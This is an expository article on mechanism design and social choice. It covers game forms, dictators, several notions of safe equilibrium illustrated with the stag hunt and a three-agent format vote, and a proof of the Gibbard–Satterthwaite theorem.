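# Can a multi-agent protocol without a dictator have a safe equilibrium? The impossibility results and their assumptions

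## Game forms, protocols and dictators

A protocol is a set of rules that turns the actions of several agents into one outcome, together with the designer's instructions for how the agents should act. Elections, auctions and the procedure by which a network of computers chooses a leader are all protocols. The agents can be people, companies or programs. Each has preferences about the outcome, and usually nothing stops an agent from disregarding the instructions. The designer therefore wants to know whether several agents can share control of a decision and still each have reason to act as intended.

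A protocol can easily have a safe equilibrium if one agent has full control. Suppose agent 1 names the outcome and the protocol ignores everyone else's messages. Agent 1 then does best by naming its real favourite, and the others lose nothing by doing what the designer asks, since their messages have no effect. The difficulty arises when agents share control. Social choice theorists study ways of turning many people's preferences into a collective decision. Mechanism designers start from a result they want and look for rules that will produce it, which is why Maskin (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Mechanism Design*, calls their subject the "engineering" side of economic theory.

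### A vote on data formats

Three AI agents, each acting for a different company, have to choose x, y or z as their shared data format for exchanging records. Each agent casts one vote. A format with at least two votes wins, and if all three votes differ, x wins.

An outcome is any result the rules can produce, here one of the three formats. A strategy is a way for one agent to act, here a vote for x, y or z. Three agents with three strategies each can produce 27 combinations of votes. Format x wins in 13 of them, and y and z win in seven each. Format x wins more often because the tie-break gives it the six combinations in which all the votes differ. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (Van Eijck, 2013) uses the same rule, plurality voting with a fixed order for breaking ties, to illustrate a formal logic of strategies. The rule treats all three agents alike, so one small table is enough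 to describe it.

| The other two vote | Agent votes x | Agent votes y | Agent votes z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | x | x | x |
| y and y | y | y | y |
| z and z | z | z | z |
| x and y | x | y | x |
| x and z | x | x | z |
| y and z | x | y | z |

The table describes a game form, which consists of a set of strategies for each agent and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. It does not include what the companies want. Gibbard introduced the idea in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and described it as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes", where utilities are numbers that measure how much a player likes each outcome. In symbols, a game form is a function g: S₁ × … × Sₙ → X, where S₁ to Sₙ are the strategy sets of the n agents and X is the set of outcomes.

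Real protocols often run for several rounds. The definition covers them because a strategy can be a complete plan of action, as Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the 1973 paper. Suppose the format agents simultaneously announce a favourite and then vote. A plan now consists of one announcement plus a vote for each of the nine pairs of announcements that the other two might make, so each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. The full table would be impractical to draw, but it is still a game form, so any theorem about all game forms applies to it.

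### Who controls the outcome

An agent is a dictator of a game form if, for every possible outcome, it has a strategy that forces that outcome whatever the others do. The format vote has no dictator. To force y, an agent would need a column of the table with y in every row, and no such column exists because the other two agents get their choice whenever they agree.

Each column contains all three formats, so an agent on its own can neither force a format nor rule one out. Miller (2007), in the encyclopedia entry *Power in Game Forms*, distinguishes the power to force an outcome from the power to preclude one, and applies both ideas to groups as well as to single agents. Any two of the format agents can together force any format.

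A veto gives an agent less power than dictatorship. Suppose x is the format already in use and the companies change the rule so that y or z replaces x only if all three agents vote for it. Each agent can then force x by voting for it, but none can force y or z. Miller calls this veto power, meaning that an agent has a strategy that guarantees one particular outcome, presumably the status quo. All three agents can hold a veto at once, provided that their vetoes all protect the same outcome. If agent 1 could force x and agent 2 could force y, they might both do so, and the rule would have to produce two different outcomes at once, which is impossible. By the same argument, no game form with at least two outcomes has two dictators.

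A dictator is also different from an agent that happens to cast the deciding vote, though people confuse the two. In the last row of the table, where the other two vote y and z, the remaining agent gets whichever of the three formats it votes for. It looks all-powerful, but it has that choice only because of how the others voted. Of the nine ways in which two agents can vote, only two leave the third a free choice among all the formats; four leave it a choice between two, and in the other three its vote changes nothing. A dictator has one strategy that yields y against all nine, while a deciding voter's strategy for getting y need only work against the votes the others actually cast.

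The companies might also draw one of the three agents at random and adopt the format it votes for. Once drawn, that agent alone determines the outcome, but before the draw each agent can only shift a one-third chance from one format to another. Gibbard's 1973 definition of a game form excludes such schemes because it requires each combination of strategies to produce a definite outcome, and a random draw gives only probabilities.

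### One set of rules, many games

The format vote becomes a game once we add the companies' preferences. A strict ranking lists the outcomes from best to worst with no ties. Gibbard allowed ties, but Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* rules them out, which makes the counting easier. Three formats allow six strict rankings, so three companies have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. The preference domain is the set of combinations for which the protocol has to work, and it is full when it contains all 216. If everybody knew that the first company had to rank z last because its software could not read z, the domain would shrink to 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 combinations.

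So one game form stands for as many as 216 different games, and the designer has to pick the rules without knowing which game the agents will be playing. The subject exists because designers lack this knowledge. A government that already knew the best choice of public works could pass a law ordering it, as Maskin remarks, and an auctioneer who knew which bidder valued a painting most could give it to that bidder. Without such knowledge, the designer needs rules that draw the information out of agents who can use it for their own ends.

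Maskin gives an example with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob, and an authority that must choose one fuel for both. The world can be in one of two states, and only Alice and Bob know which.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | What the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

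The authority wants each of them to get their first or second choice. It could ask both to report the state and toss a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

In Maskin's alternative, Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob picks Left or Right, and the two choices together determine the fuel: Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear, and Bottom and Right gas. Neither is a dictator, though each can rule out two fuels. Alice, for example, rules out nuclear and gas by picking Top. The rules are the same in each state, but they produce a different game in each, with a different fuel as the predictable result.

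### Dominant strategies and two kinds of equilibrium

The prediction depends on what an agent has reason to do. A strategy is dominant for an agent if it is at least as good for that agent as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob. It gets him oil instead of coal if Alice plays Top, and nuclear instead of gas if she plays Bottom, and he prefers the result of Left in both cases. Alice has no dominant strategy in that state, because Top is better for her against Left and Bottom is better against Right. In the format vote, voting for x is dominant for an agent whose company ranks x first, but an agent with another favourite sometimes does better by voting for its second choice.

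Alice can still work out what to do, because she expects Bob to play Left, and against Left she prefers Top. The pair (Top, Left) is a Nash equilibrium. This is a profile of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by a unilateral deviation, meaning a change in its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. Bob would get coal instead of oil if he alone switched, and Alice would get nuclear power, her last choice, if she alone did. In state 2 the equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), and the fuel is gas. The authority gets what it wants in both states without anyone telling it directly which state it is in.

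An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to assume anything about what the others will do, but a Nash equilibrium depends on the others playing their equilibrium strategies. It guarantees an agent nothing if they deviate, and its outcome can be bad for everyone. For example, if all three format agents vote for a format that every company ranks last, no single agent can change the result, so those votes are also an equilibrium.

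Alice and Bob both know the state, and therefore each other's rankings, but agents that act for rival companies may know only their own. For them the useful notion is the ex post equilibrium, a set of strategies, each depending only on the agent's own preferences, that form a Nash equilibrium whatever the preferences turn out to be. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, describe it as an equilibrium from which no agent would want to depart even if it learned everybody else's private information. Each agent still needs to be confident that the others will follow their equilibrium strategies.

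Maskin's energy rules show that an ex post equilibrium can depend on the preference domain. Suppose Alice plays Top when she has her state 1 ranking and Bottom when she has her state 2 ranking, and Bob chooses Left or Right in the same way. If the two rankings always change together, these strategies are an ex post equilibrium. If the rankings can vary separately, two more combinations are possible, and the same strategies are no longer an equilibrium. For example, when Alice has her state 1 ranking and Bob has his state 2 ranking, she plays Top, he plays Right, and the fuel is coal, which both rank third. Alice could have got gas, her favourite, by switching to Bottom alone, and Bob could have got oil, his favourite, by switching to Left alone.

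Nisan proves that, when any combination of agents' preferences is possible, ex post equilibrium differs from dominance only because the game form includes actions that agents never take in the equilibrium, whatever their preferences. Removing those actions makes each agent's equilibrium strategy dominant. If agents could send only the messages their instructions might call for, each agent could do no better than to follow its instructions, whatever messages the others sent.

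### What the designer asks for

A game form by itself does not define "honest" or "cheating", so a vote for z is neither. Vlek points out in a set of slides that manipulation can be defined only after adding, for each agent, a function that maps every ranking to the strategy that counts as its honest expression. Shneidman and Parkes include this addition in their definition of a protocol for computer networks, which has three components: an outcome rule, the strategies available to each machine, and a suggested strategy, which is the algorithm the designer wants the machine to run. The intended profile is the list of suggested strategies, one per agent. In the format vote, the designer intends each agent to vote for the format that its company ranks first.

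The outcome rule and the intended strategies together define a social choice function, a rule that assigns one outcome to every combination of the agents' preferences. Suppose the first company ranks the formats x, y, z, the second ranks them y, z, x, and the third ranks them z, x, y. The intended votes are then x, y and z, all different, and the social choice function assigns x to this combination of rankings. But the agents may not cast those votes. Van Eijck works through the same rankings and finds that the second company gains by voting for z.

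Social choice functions can also have dictators, though the definition differs slightly from the one for game forms. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, calls a voting rule dictatorial if there is "a single fixed voter" whose favourite wins at every combination of preferences.

A dictator of a game form can force any outcome, while a dictator of a social choice function always gets its favourite outcome. A protocol's game form can have a dictator even when its social choice function does not. For example, a protocol might give agent 1 the sole right to name the format but instruct it to name its company's last choice. The designer would have little reason to expect agent 1 to comply.

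Shneidman and Parkes describe a less absurd case of the same problem. A designer wants the most powerful computer in a network to run a heavy processing task, but the machines belong to many organisations. Each machine is supposed to report its true computing power, and then all of them run an algorithm to elect a leader. The code is correct, but the network still fails to elect the most powerful machine. The winner has to take resources away from its owner's jobs, so an administrator who foresees this has a reason to change the code.

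That administrator can do more than submit a false report. Shneidman and Parkes distinguish between revealing information, passing on other machines' messages and carrying out part of the computation, and an agent can depart from the design in any of them. If the three format agents had no trusted party to collect and count the votes, an agent relaying another's vote could alter it, and an agent counting the votes could announce the wrong winner. The game form would then need strategies for relaying and counting too, so the table with three columns would no longer describe it.

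## What it means for an equilibrium to be safe

"Safe equilibrium" has no settled meaning, so even after listing every action the agents can take, the designer has to decide what the protocol should withstand. The term can mean that no agent gains by deviating alone, that an agent that follows its instructions isn't harmed when others ignore theirs, that the outcome stays acceptable to the designer after a deviation, or that no agent can hurt another without making itself worse off. An equilibrium can have one of these properties without the others, so a proof that no protocol achieves one of them may not rule out the others.

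The stag hunt game shows the differences. Two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they catch one and each gets 4 units of food. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. In each cell of the table, hunter 1's payoff comes first.

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
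| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

### Nothing to gain by deviating alone

Joint stag hunting is a Nash equilibrium because a hunter who alone switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Joint hare hunting is also a Nash equilibrium because a hunter who alone switches to stag gets nothing. Unless another sense is named, "safe equilibrium" here means that no agent gains by deviating alone from the intended profile. A designer could intend either equilibrium, and both are safe in this sense.

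This property comes in three strengths. Every dominant-strategy equilibrium is also an ex post equilibrium, and every ex post equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium for each combination of preferences. Neither statement holds in reverse.

If the payoffs in the table are the only ones possible, it is an ex post equilibrium for both players to hunt stag. Hunting stag is not a dominant strategy, however, because a player does better by hunting hare when the other hunts hare.

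Maskin's energy rules have a Nash equilibrium for each of the four combinations of Alice's and Bob's rankings, but no ex post equilibrium if all four can occur. Left is dominant for Bob with his state 1 ranking, and Bottom is dominant for Alice with her state 2 ranking. Only one pair of strategies could then be an ex post equilibrium, and it fails because it produces coal when Alice has her state 1 ranking and Bob has his state 2 ranking, which is not a Nash equilibrium outcome for those rankings.

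Gibbard's theorem concerns dominant strategies. It does not rule out protocols in which following the instructions is best only if the others follow theirs. The results on Nash implementation address those protocols.

All three versions consider one deviating agent at a time. The slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* show why this matters with a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. When all pick 0, no single player gains by switching to 1, but any two can double their payoffs by switching together. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of k players can gain by a coordinated deviation, and for k above 1 many games have no such equilibrium.

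### Protection from agents that misbehave

An equilibrium strategy, even a dominant one, doesn't protect the agent that plays it from a bad outcome. Voting for x is a dominant strategy for a company that ranks format x first, but the company still ends up with y if the other two vote for y. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is an equilibrium, but a hunter who hunts stag goes hungry if the partner hunts hare.

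This can happen even when the partner is neither foolish nor hostile. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that agents that follow different Nash equilibria can end up with less than they could have secured on their own. For example, one hunter may follow the equilibrium in which both hunt stag while the other follows the one in which both hunt hare, and the stag hunter then gets 0.

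A maximin strategy avoids this by making the agent's worst-case expected payoff as high as possible. For a hunter, that means hunting hare, which guarantees 3 whatever the partner wants or believes. But two hunters who both do this each get 1 unit less than if they had both hunted stag. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in some other games, two maximin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium, and that this can remain true after small changes to the payoffs if at least one player has three or more actions.

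Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, measures what an agent gives up for a guarantee by comparing the payoff it can guarantee itself with its payoff in equilibrium. Suppose two agents each send a message over one of two lines. The fast line is worth 15 to an agent that has it to itself and the slow line 12, and sharing a line halves its value. An agent that picks the fast line with probability 4/9 gets 10 on average, whatever the other does. In a Nash equilibrium where each picks the fast line with probability 2/3, each agent also gets 10 on average. But the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that average, because it yields only 9 against an agent that always takes the fast line.

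The guarantee here therefore equals the agent's payoff in that equilibrium. The game has two other equilibria, in which the agents take different lines and one gets 15 and the other 12. Tennenholtz's general measure compares a strategy's guarantee with the lowest Nash equilibrium payoff. A strategy is C-competitive if, as the number of agents grows, that payoff is at most C times the guarantee. When many agents share the two lines and the slow line is at least half as good as the fast one, he finds a 9/8-competitive strategy, which guarantees an agent at least eight ninths of the lowest equilibrium payoff. In other games the guarantee falls short even with two agents, as in his example where an agent can guarantee itself 50 but gets 52 in the only equilibrium.

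In the stag hunt, the choice of benchmark makes caution look better than it is. The lowest Nash payoff is 3, which hunting hare guarantees, so the ratio is 1 even though both players would get 4 by hunting stag together.

### When the stag is worth the risk

A hunter who thinks misbehaviour is possible but unlikely may not want to plan for the worst case. If the partner hunts hare with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4(1 − p) on average and hunting hare is worth 3. Hunting stag is therefore at least as good as hunting hare when 4(1 − p) ≥ 3, which means p is at most 1/4.

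Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, builds a probability of this kind into the definition of equilibrium. For two agents, choose numbers ε₁ and ε₂ between 0 and 1. A pair of strategies σ₁ and σ₂ is an ε-safe equilibrium if each can be written as

σᵢ = (1 − εᵢ)ρᵢ + εᵢτᵢ,

where ρᵢ is a best response to the other agent's strategy and τᵢ is a strategy that makes the other agent's payoff as low as possible. Agent i thus behaves rationally with probability 1 − εᵢ and does its worst the rest of the time. With more than two agents, Ganzfried singles out one to protect. That agent plays a best response, and each of the others mixes its own best response with the strategy that most harms the protected agent.

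We can apply this definition to the stag hunt with ε₁ = 0. If hunter 1 hunts stag, hunter 2's best response is stag and its most harmful action is hare, so hunter 2 hunts hare with probability ε₂. Stag is a best response for hunter 1 only if 4(1 − ε₂) ≥ 3, which again limits ε₂ to 1/4. Above that limit, hunter 1 has to hunt hare. Joint hare hunting satisfies the definition at every value of ε₂. Hunter 1 gets 3 from hunting hare whatever hunter 2 does, so hare counts as hunter 2's most harmful action as well as its best response.

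The limit depends on how much harm the other agent can do. Ganzfried works through the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver gets a payoff of −10 in a crash and between −1 and 1 otherwise. A cautious driver should always swerve if the chance of a malicious opponent exceeds one in ten.

Ganzfried proves that an ε-safe equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many agents and actions. For two agents, the proof splits each into a rational half and a malicious half, which makes a four-player game, and applies Nash's theorem that every such game has an equilibrium. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. The hardness proof gives each agent an extra action so bad for everyone that only the malicious halves would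 use it. The rational halves of any safe equilibrium then form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The running time of Ganzfried's exact algorithm depends heavily on the size of the game. It solved random two-player games with 20 actions each in under a second on average, but took almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

This kind of safety protects an agent only on average. When ε₂ is 1/5, hunting stag still satisfies the definition because its expected payoff is 3.2, but the hunter gets nothing one time in five. The hunter also needs a reasonable estimate of ε₂, which the definition doesn't provide.

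### Deterring gain without preventing harm

Cryptographers have found cases in which a protocol can stop groups from profiting but can't protect the agents that follow it. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) considers three or more parties that each bet one unit on whether a coin toss will come out 0 or 1, and that carry out the toss by exchanging messages. Suppose one party bets on 0 and all the others bet on 1. Each party commits to a random bit without revealing it. The party that bet on 0 reveals its bit first, and then the others reveal theirs. The bits together determine the result, but if a party that bet on 1 refuses to reveal its bit, the result is 0.

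A party that refuses makes its own bet lose, so it can't profit by refusing. Chung and colleagues show that no coalition, even one containing all parties but one, can noticeably raise its total expected winnings, given standard cryptographic assumptions and limits on its computing power. But the refusal also makes every honest party that bet on 1 lose its stake. They prove that under any protocol for these bets, a malicious coalition of all parties but one can lower the honest party's expected winnings. If at least two parties bet on each side, no protocol can stop a coalition of that size from raising its own expected winnings, and none can stop it from lowering the honest party's.

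An agent can sacrifice its payoff inside a protocol and still gain from rewards outside it. For example, a bribe of more than 1 unit is enough to make a hunter abandon the stag. An abstract from IACR (2025), the association of cryptology researchers, raises this objection to Rapidash, a protocol for swapping digital assets whose equilibrium withstands collusion but accounts only for rewards inside the system. The proposed remedy, "bounded maximin fairness", protects honest participants as long as outside incentives stay below some bound. Work on consensus protocols uses a related condition, (k,t)-robustness, under which k colluding agents can't gain and t agents behaving arbitrarily can't harm the rest.

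### Outcomes the designer can accept

A designer may care more about the outcome of a deviation than about who loses from it. In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) let the designer specify a set of acceptable outcomes for each state of the world and require that the outcome stay in that set when up to k agents deviate from an equilibrium. Fault-tolerant implementation, an older idea, also limits the damage a few faulty agents can do.

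Suppose the designer of the hunt can't accept any outcome in which a hunter goes hungry. Joint stag hunting fails this test because if one hunter abandons it, the other gets 0. Joint hare hunting also fails, because a hunter who switches to stag gets 0. The designer can't accept that outcome even though the deviator caused its own loss and the hunter who followed the plan is protected. A designer who only wants the two hunters to bring home at least 3 units between them could accept either equilibrium.

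Whether an equilibrium is safe also depends on how many agents deviate. A unanimous format vote for x still gives x if one agent deviates, but two deviators can change the result to y or z.

### No harm without cost

Nash equilibrium also doesn't account for spite, since an agent that is indifferent between two actions has no reason to avoid the one that hurts its partner. *Games with Secure Equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski, 2004) therefore assumes that each of two players first maximises its own payoff and then, among equally good options, minimises the other's. It calls a Nash equilibrium secure if any deviation that lowers the other player's payoff also lowers the deviator's own. The paper's motivation is the verification of computer systems made of several components, where an engineer may only need to show that each component works as long as the others don't sabotage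 their own tasks.

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 3. But it isn't secure, because the column player can switch to Right and still get 3 while cutting the row player's payoff from 3 to 1, and the row player can do the same to the column player by switching to Bottom. Chatterjee and colleagues mistakenly call it the game's only Nash equilibrium. Bottom and Right form another, since either player would drop from 2 to 1 by switching alone. That equilibrium is secure, so in this game players who want security have to accept 2 each instead of 3.

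The example depends on an agent being indifferent between outcomes. If every agent ranks the outcomes strictly, every Nash equilibrium is secure against single agents. An agent that deviates alone from a Nash equilibrium can't get a better outcome, so if it is no worse off, the outcome is the same as before and nobody is hurt. Secure equilibrium becomes a separate requirement when an agent can be indifferent between outcomes that matter to somebody else, as an AI agent might be if its instructions don't mention the other parties.

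With three or more agents, it is less clear what security should mean. Suppose agent 1 chooses between payoffs of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) for the three agents, and the other two do nothing. Whichever it chooses, it could switch without lowering its own payoff and hurt another agent. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) uses this example to show that even a very simple game can lack a secure equilibrium if the definition rules out every such switch that hurts anyone. The paper instead rules out a switch only if it hurts at least one other agent and benefits none. Both choices then count as secure, and such equilibria exist in a broad class of games in which agents take turns and see all earlier moves. However, this definition still allows agent 1 to reduce agent 2's payoff from 2 to 0, because agent 3 gains.

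### Safe protocols and strong secure equilibria

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the strict version and extends it to groups. A profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no coalition can deviate in a way that makes some outsider worse off without making any of its own members worse off. This alone doesn't imply Nash equilibrium, because an agent might be able to gain by deviating without hurting anyone.

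To define a safe protocol for a task such as exchanging messages or goods, the designer lists the results that would wrong each agent. If Alice and Bob are exchanging items, Bob is wronged when he ends up with neither item. An attack is a deviation from the protocol by an alliance of agents that wrongs someone outside the alliance and no one in it. A protocol is safe if it allows no attack.

This becomes a game if each agent gets a payoff of 0 when the result wrongs it and 1 otherwise. Brice and colleagues prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every profile it permits is a strong secure equilibrium in which all agents get 1. Under a safe protocol, no agent is wronged while everyone complies, so every agent gets 1. An attack is a deviation that keeps the alliance members' payoffs at 1 and lowers an outsider's to 0, which is exactly what a strong secure equilibrium rules out. The profile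 is also a Nash equilibrium of this game, because no agent can get more than 1.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a wrong. With the original payoffs, joint stag hunting is a strong secure equilibrium, since a hunter who leaves the partner hungry loses 1 unit. The protocol is also safe if any payoff below 4 counts as a wrong, since the deviator is then wronged too. But if only going hungry counts as a wrong, switching to hare is an attack, because it wrongs the partner but not the deviator. Reducing the payoffs to 0 and 1 in this way removes the loss that deterred the switch.

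Alice and Bob can't exchange their items safely on their own, because either could accept the other's item and refuse to send anything back. A trusted third party that can force delivery solves the problem, and repetition can partly solve it. Brice and colleagues describe three agents who exchange items indefinitely and take turns as go-between for the other two. Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob, but Bob would then stop dealing with both of them, and Charlie would lose a trading partner and gain nothing.

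### How the properties compare

The two equilibria of the stag hunt differ in which of these properties they have, and different impossibility results apply to each property.

| Property | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Impossibility result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent gains by deviating alone | Yes | Yes | Gibbard's theorem, for dominant strategies; the limits on Nash implementation, for Nash equilibrium |
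| A compliant agent loses nothing if others deviate | No | Yes | Chung and colleagues, for coin tosses |
| Nobody goes hungry after one deviation | No | No | Gavan and Penta, for acceptable outcomes when the preference domain is rich |
| No agent can hurt another at no cost to itself | Yes | Yes | Brice and colleagues, for two-party exchange without a trusted third party |

The impossibility results for (k,t)-robust consensus protocols belong in both of the first two rows, because they concern both what colluding agents can gain and what compliant agents can lose.

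## Gibbard's theorem: dominant strategies and dictatorship

An agent with a dominant strategy has a strong reason to follow its instructions, because it never has to guess what the others will do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that a protocol with three or more possible outcomes can give every agent a dominant strategy, whatever the agents' preferences, only if one of them is a dictator. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for voting rules, published in 1975, as Demuynck notes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026). Vlek reports that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but they had a proof only for a restricted class of rules.

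### How the format vote fails

Suppose the three companies in the format vote have these rankings, where > means "is better than":

| Agent | Ranking | Honest vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > y > z | x |
| 2 | y > z > x | y |
| 3 | z > y > x | z |

The honest votes all differ, so the tie-break gives x, which agent 3 ranks last. If agent 3 votes for y instead, y wins by two votes to one, which agent 3 prefers. This is manipulation, in which an agent misrepresents its preferences and gets an outcome it likes better than the one it would get by voting honestly.

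The designer can't solve the problem by telling agents with this ranking to vote for y. If the other two voted for x and z, agent 3 would get its favourite by voting for z, while voting for y would produce a three-way tie, which x wins. Agent 3's best vote depends on what the others do, so it has no dominant strategy. Neither does any agent with the ranking y > z > x. For the other four rankings the honest vote is dominant, so the rule fails only for agents that rank x last.

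The companies might try breaking ties differently, collecting full rankings instead of single votes, or letting the agents exchange messages before they vote. None of these changes can give every agent a dominant strategy for every ranking, as long as all three formats can still win and no agent can force whichever format it likes.

### The two theorems and their premises

According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a social choice function has a dictator if it meets four conditions:

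1. It has at least three attainable outcomes. An outcome counts only if some combination of rankings produces it, so a list of ten formats doesn't help if only two of them can ever win. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, accordingly defines a dictator as an agent that always gets its favourite among the attainable outcomes.
2. Each combination of rankings produces one definite outcome, with no unresolved ties and no element of chance.
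3. The preference domain is full, so every combination of strict rankings is possible.
4. The function is strategy-proof: no agent ever gains by misreporting, whatever its true ranking and whatever the others report.

Gibbard's theorem for game forms keeps the first three conditions, except that an outcome now counts as attainable if some combination of strategies produces it. The fourth condition now requires every agent to have a dominant strategy for every ranking it might have. Gibbard calls a game form that meets this requirement "straightforward" and concludes that one agent must be able to force any attainable outcome. This theorem is more general because a strategy can be anything, such as a bid, a set of grades, a computer program or a plan for ten rounds of negotiation.

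A social choice function with a dictator is always strategy-proof, since the dictator gets its favourite by reporting honestly and no other agent's report affects the outcome. With two agents and three outcomes, there are 36 combinations of rankings, so there are 3³⁶, or about 150 quadrillion, different social choice functions. Of those that can produce all three outcomes, exactly two are strategy-proof, and both are dictatorships, one always picking agent 1's favourite and the other agent 2's.

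A game form can have a dictator without giving every agent a dominant strategy. For example, agent 1 might be able to either choose the format or abstain. If it abstains, the other two agents vote, and x wins if they disagree. Agent 1 is a dictator, but if agent 2 ranks x last, its best vote depends on how agent 3 votes, so it has no dominant strategy.

### Option sets

Gibbard's own proof relies on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for combining agents' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that such a method must have a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how the agents rank those two. In Vlek's outline of the proof, Gibbard starts with a strategy-proof function and uses it to compare each pair of outcomes. He moves both outcomes to the top of every agent's ranking, keeps each agent's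 order between them, and checks which one the function picks. These comparisons give a collective ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, and Gibbard shows that this agent is also the dictator of the original function.

A more direct proof uses each agent's option set, which contains the outcomes the agent can still bring about once the others have reported. Several economists developed the idea around 1980, but Weymark credits Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990) with showing how useful it was. Their proof of a version of the theorem was largely responsible for reviving interest in strategy-proofness.

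Each row of the format vote's table gives an option set of one, two or three formats, depending on how the other two agents vote. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) calls these sets menus and uses them to measure how much freedom a protocol gives each agent. In a dictatorship, the dictator's menu always contains every outcome and everyone else's contains just one. The proof shows that no other arrangement of menus is possible for strategy-proof functions with at least three outcomes.

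### The proof for two agents and three outcomes

Let f be a strategy-proof social choice function for two agents that can produce x, y and z. If agent 1 reports the ranking P₁, agent 2's option set is

O₂(P₁) = {f(P₁, P₂) : P₂ is any of the six rankings}.

Agent 1's option set O₁(P₂) is defined in the same way. The proof establishes five facts about these sets.

1. *Each agent gets the best outcome in its option set.* If agent 2's set contained something better than the outcome of its honest report, agent 2 could get it by reporting a different ranking, and f would not be strategy-proof. Basteck and Lojkine attribute this way of describing strategy-proofness to Peter Hammond, who published it in 1979. It relies on each pair of reports having one definite outcome, because a ranking of x, y and z doesn't tell us how an agent would compare lotteries over them.

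2. *Agent 1's favourite is always in agent 2's option set.* Let the favourite be x. Since x is attainable, some pair of reports produces it. Keep agent 2's report from that pair. Now x is in agent 1's option set, and agent 1 gets the best outcome in that set, so its honest report also leads to x. Agent 2 therefore has a report that produces x when agent 1 is honest. It follows that an outcome wins whenever both agents report it as their favourite, because it is in agent 2's option set and agent 2 gets the best outcome there.

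3. *Agent 2's option set depends only on which outcome agent 1 puts first.* Two rankings put x first, namely x > y > z and x > z > y. Both give agent 2 an option set that contains x. If the sets differed, one of them would contain some other outcome that the other set lacked. Say this outcome is y, and let agent 2 have the ranking y > x > z. The result would then be y after one of agent 1's reports and x after the other. If agent 1's true ranking were the one that led to y, it could get x, its favourite, by reporting the other. This step needs the full preference domain, because the ranking y > x > z has to be possible for agent 2.

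4. *Agent 2's option set never contains exactly two outcomes.* Suppose that it were {x, y} when agent 1 puts x first. Since only agent 1's favourite matters, we can take agent 1's ranking to be x > z > y. Let agent 2's ranking be z > y > x. Agent 2 can't get z, so the outcome is y, which agent 1 ranks last. But if agent 1 claimed that z was its favourite, both reports would put z first and z would win. Agent 1 prefers z to y, so it would gain by lying. The argument against {x, z} is the same with y and z swapped, and again it works only if both agents can have the required rankings.

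5. *Agent 2's option set has the same size whatever agent 1 reports.* The set must contain either one outcome or all three. Suppose it were {x} when agent 1 puts x first but contained everything when agent 1 puts y first. Let agent 1's true ranking be y > x > z and let agent 2's favourite be z. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets z, which agent 1 ranks last. Agent 1 could have got x by putting x first. The same argument works for any other pair of favourites.

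If agent 2 always has just one option, that option must be agent 1's favourite, so agent 1 is the dictator. If agent 2 always has all three options, it always gets its own favourite, so agent 2 is the dictator. The proof also works with more than three outcomes, where x, y and z are any three of them.

The last fact depends on there being a third outcome. If x and y are the only formats and y wins only if both agents vote for it, agent 2's option set is {x} when agent 1 votes for x, and {x, y} when agent 1 votes for y. The set's size changes, but agent 1 never regrets an honest vote for y, because there is no third format that agent 2 could impose with the larger set. The rule is strategy-proof, and neither agent is a dictator.

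The third and fourth facts show that the proof depends heavily on the full domain. Together they use all six rankings when the names of the outcomes are interchanged. Excluding even one ranking for both agents can make a rule without a dictator possible.

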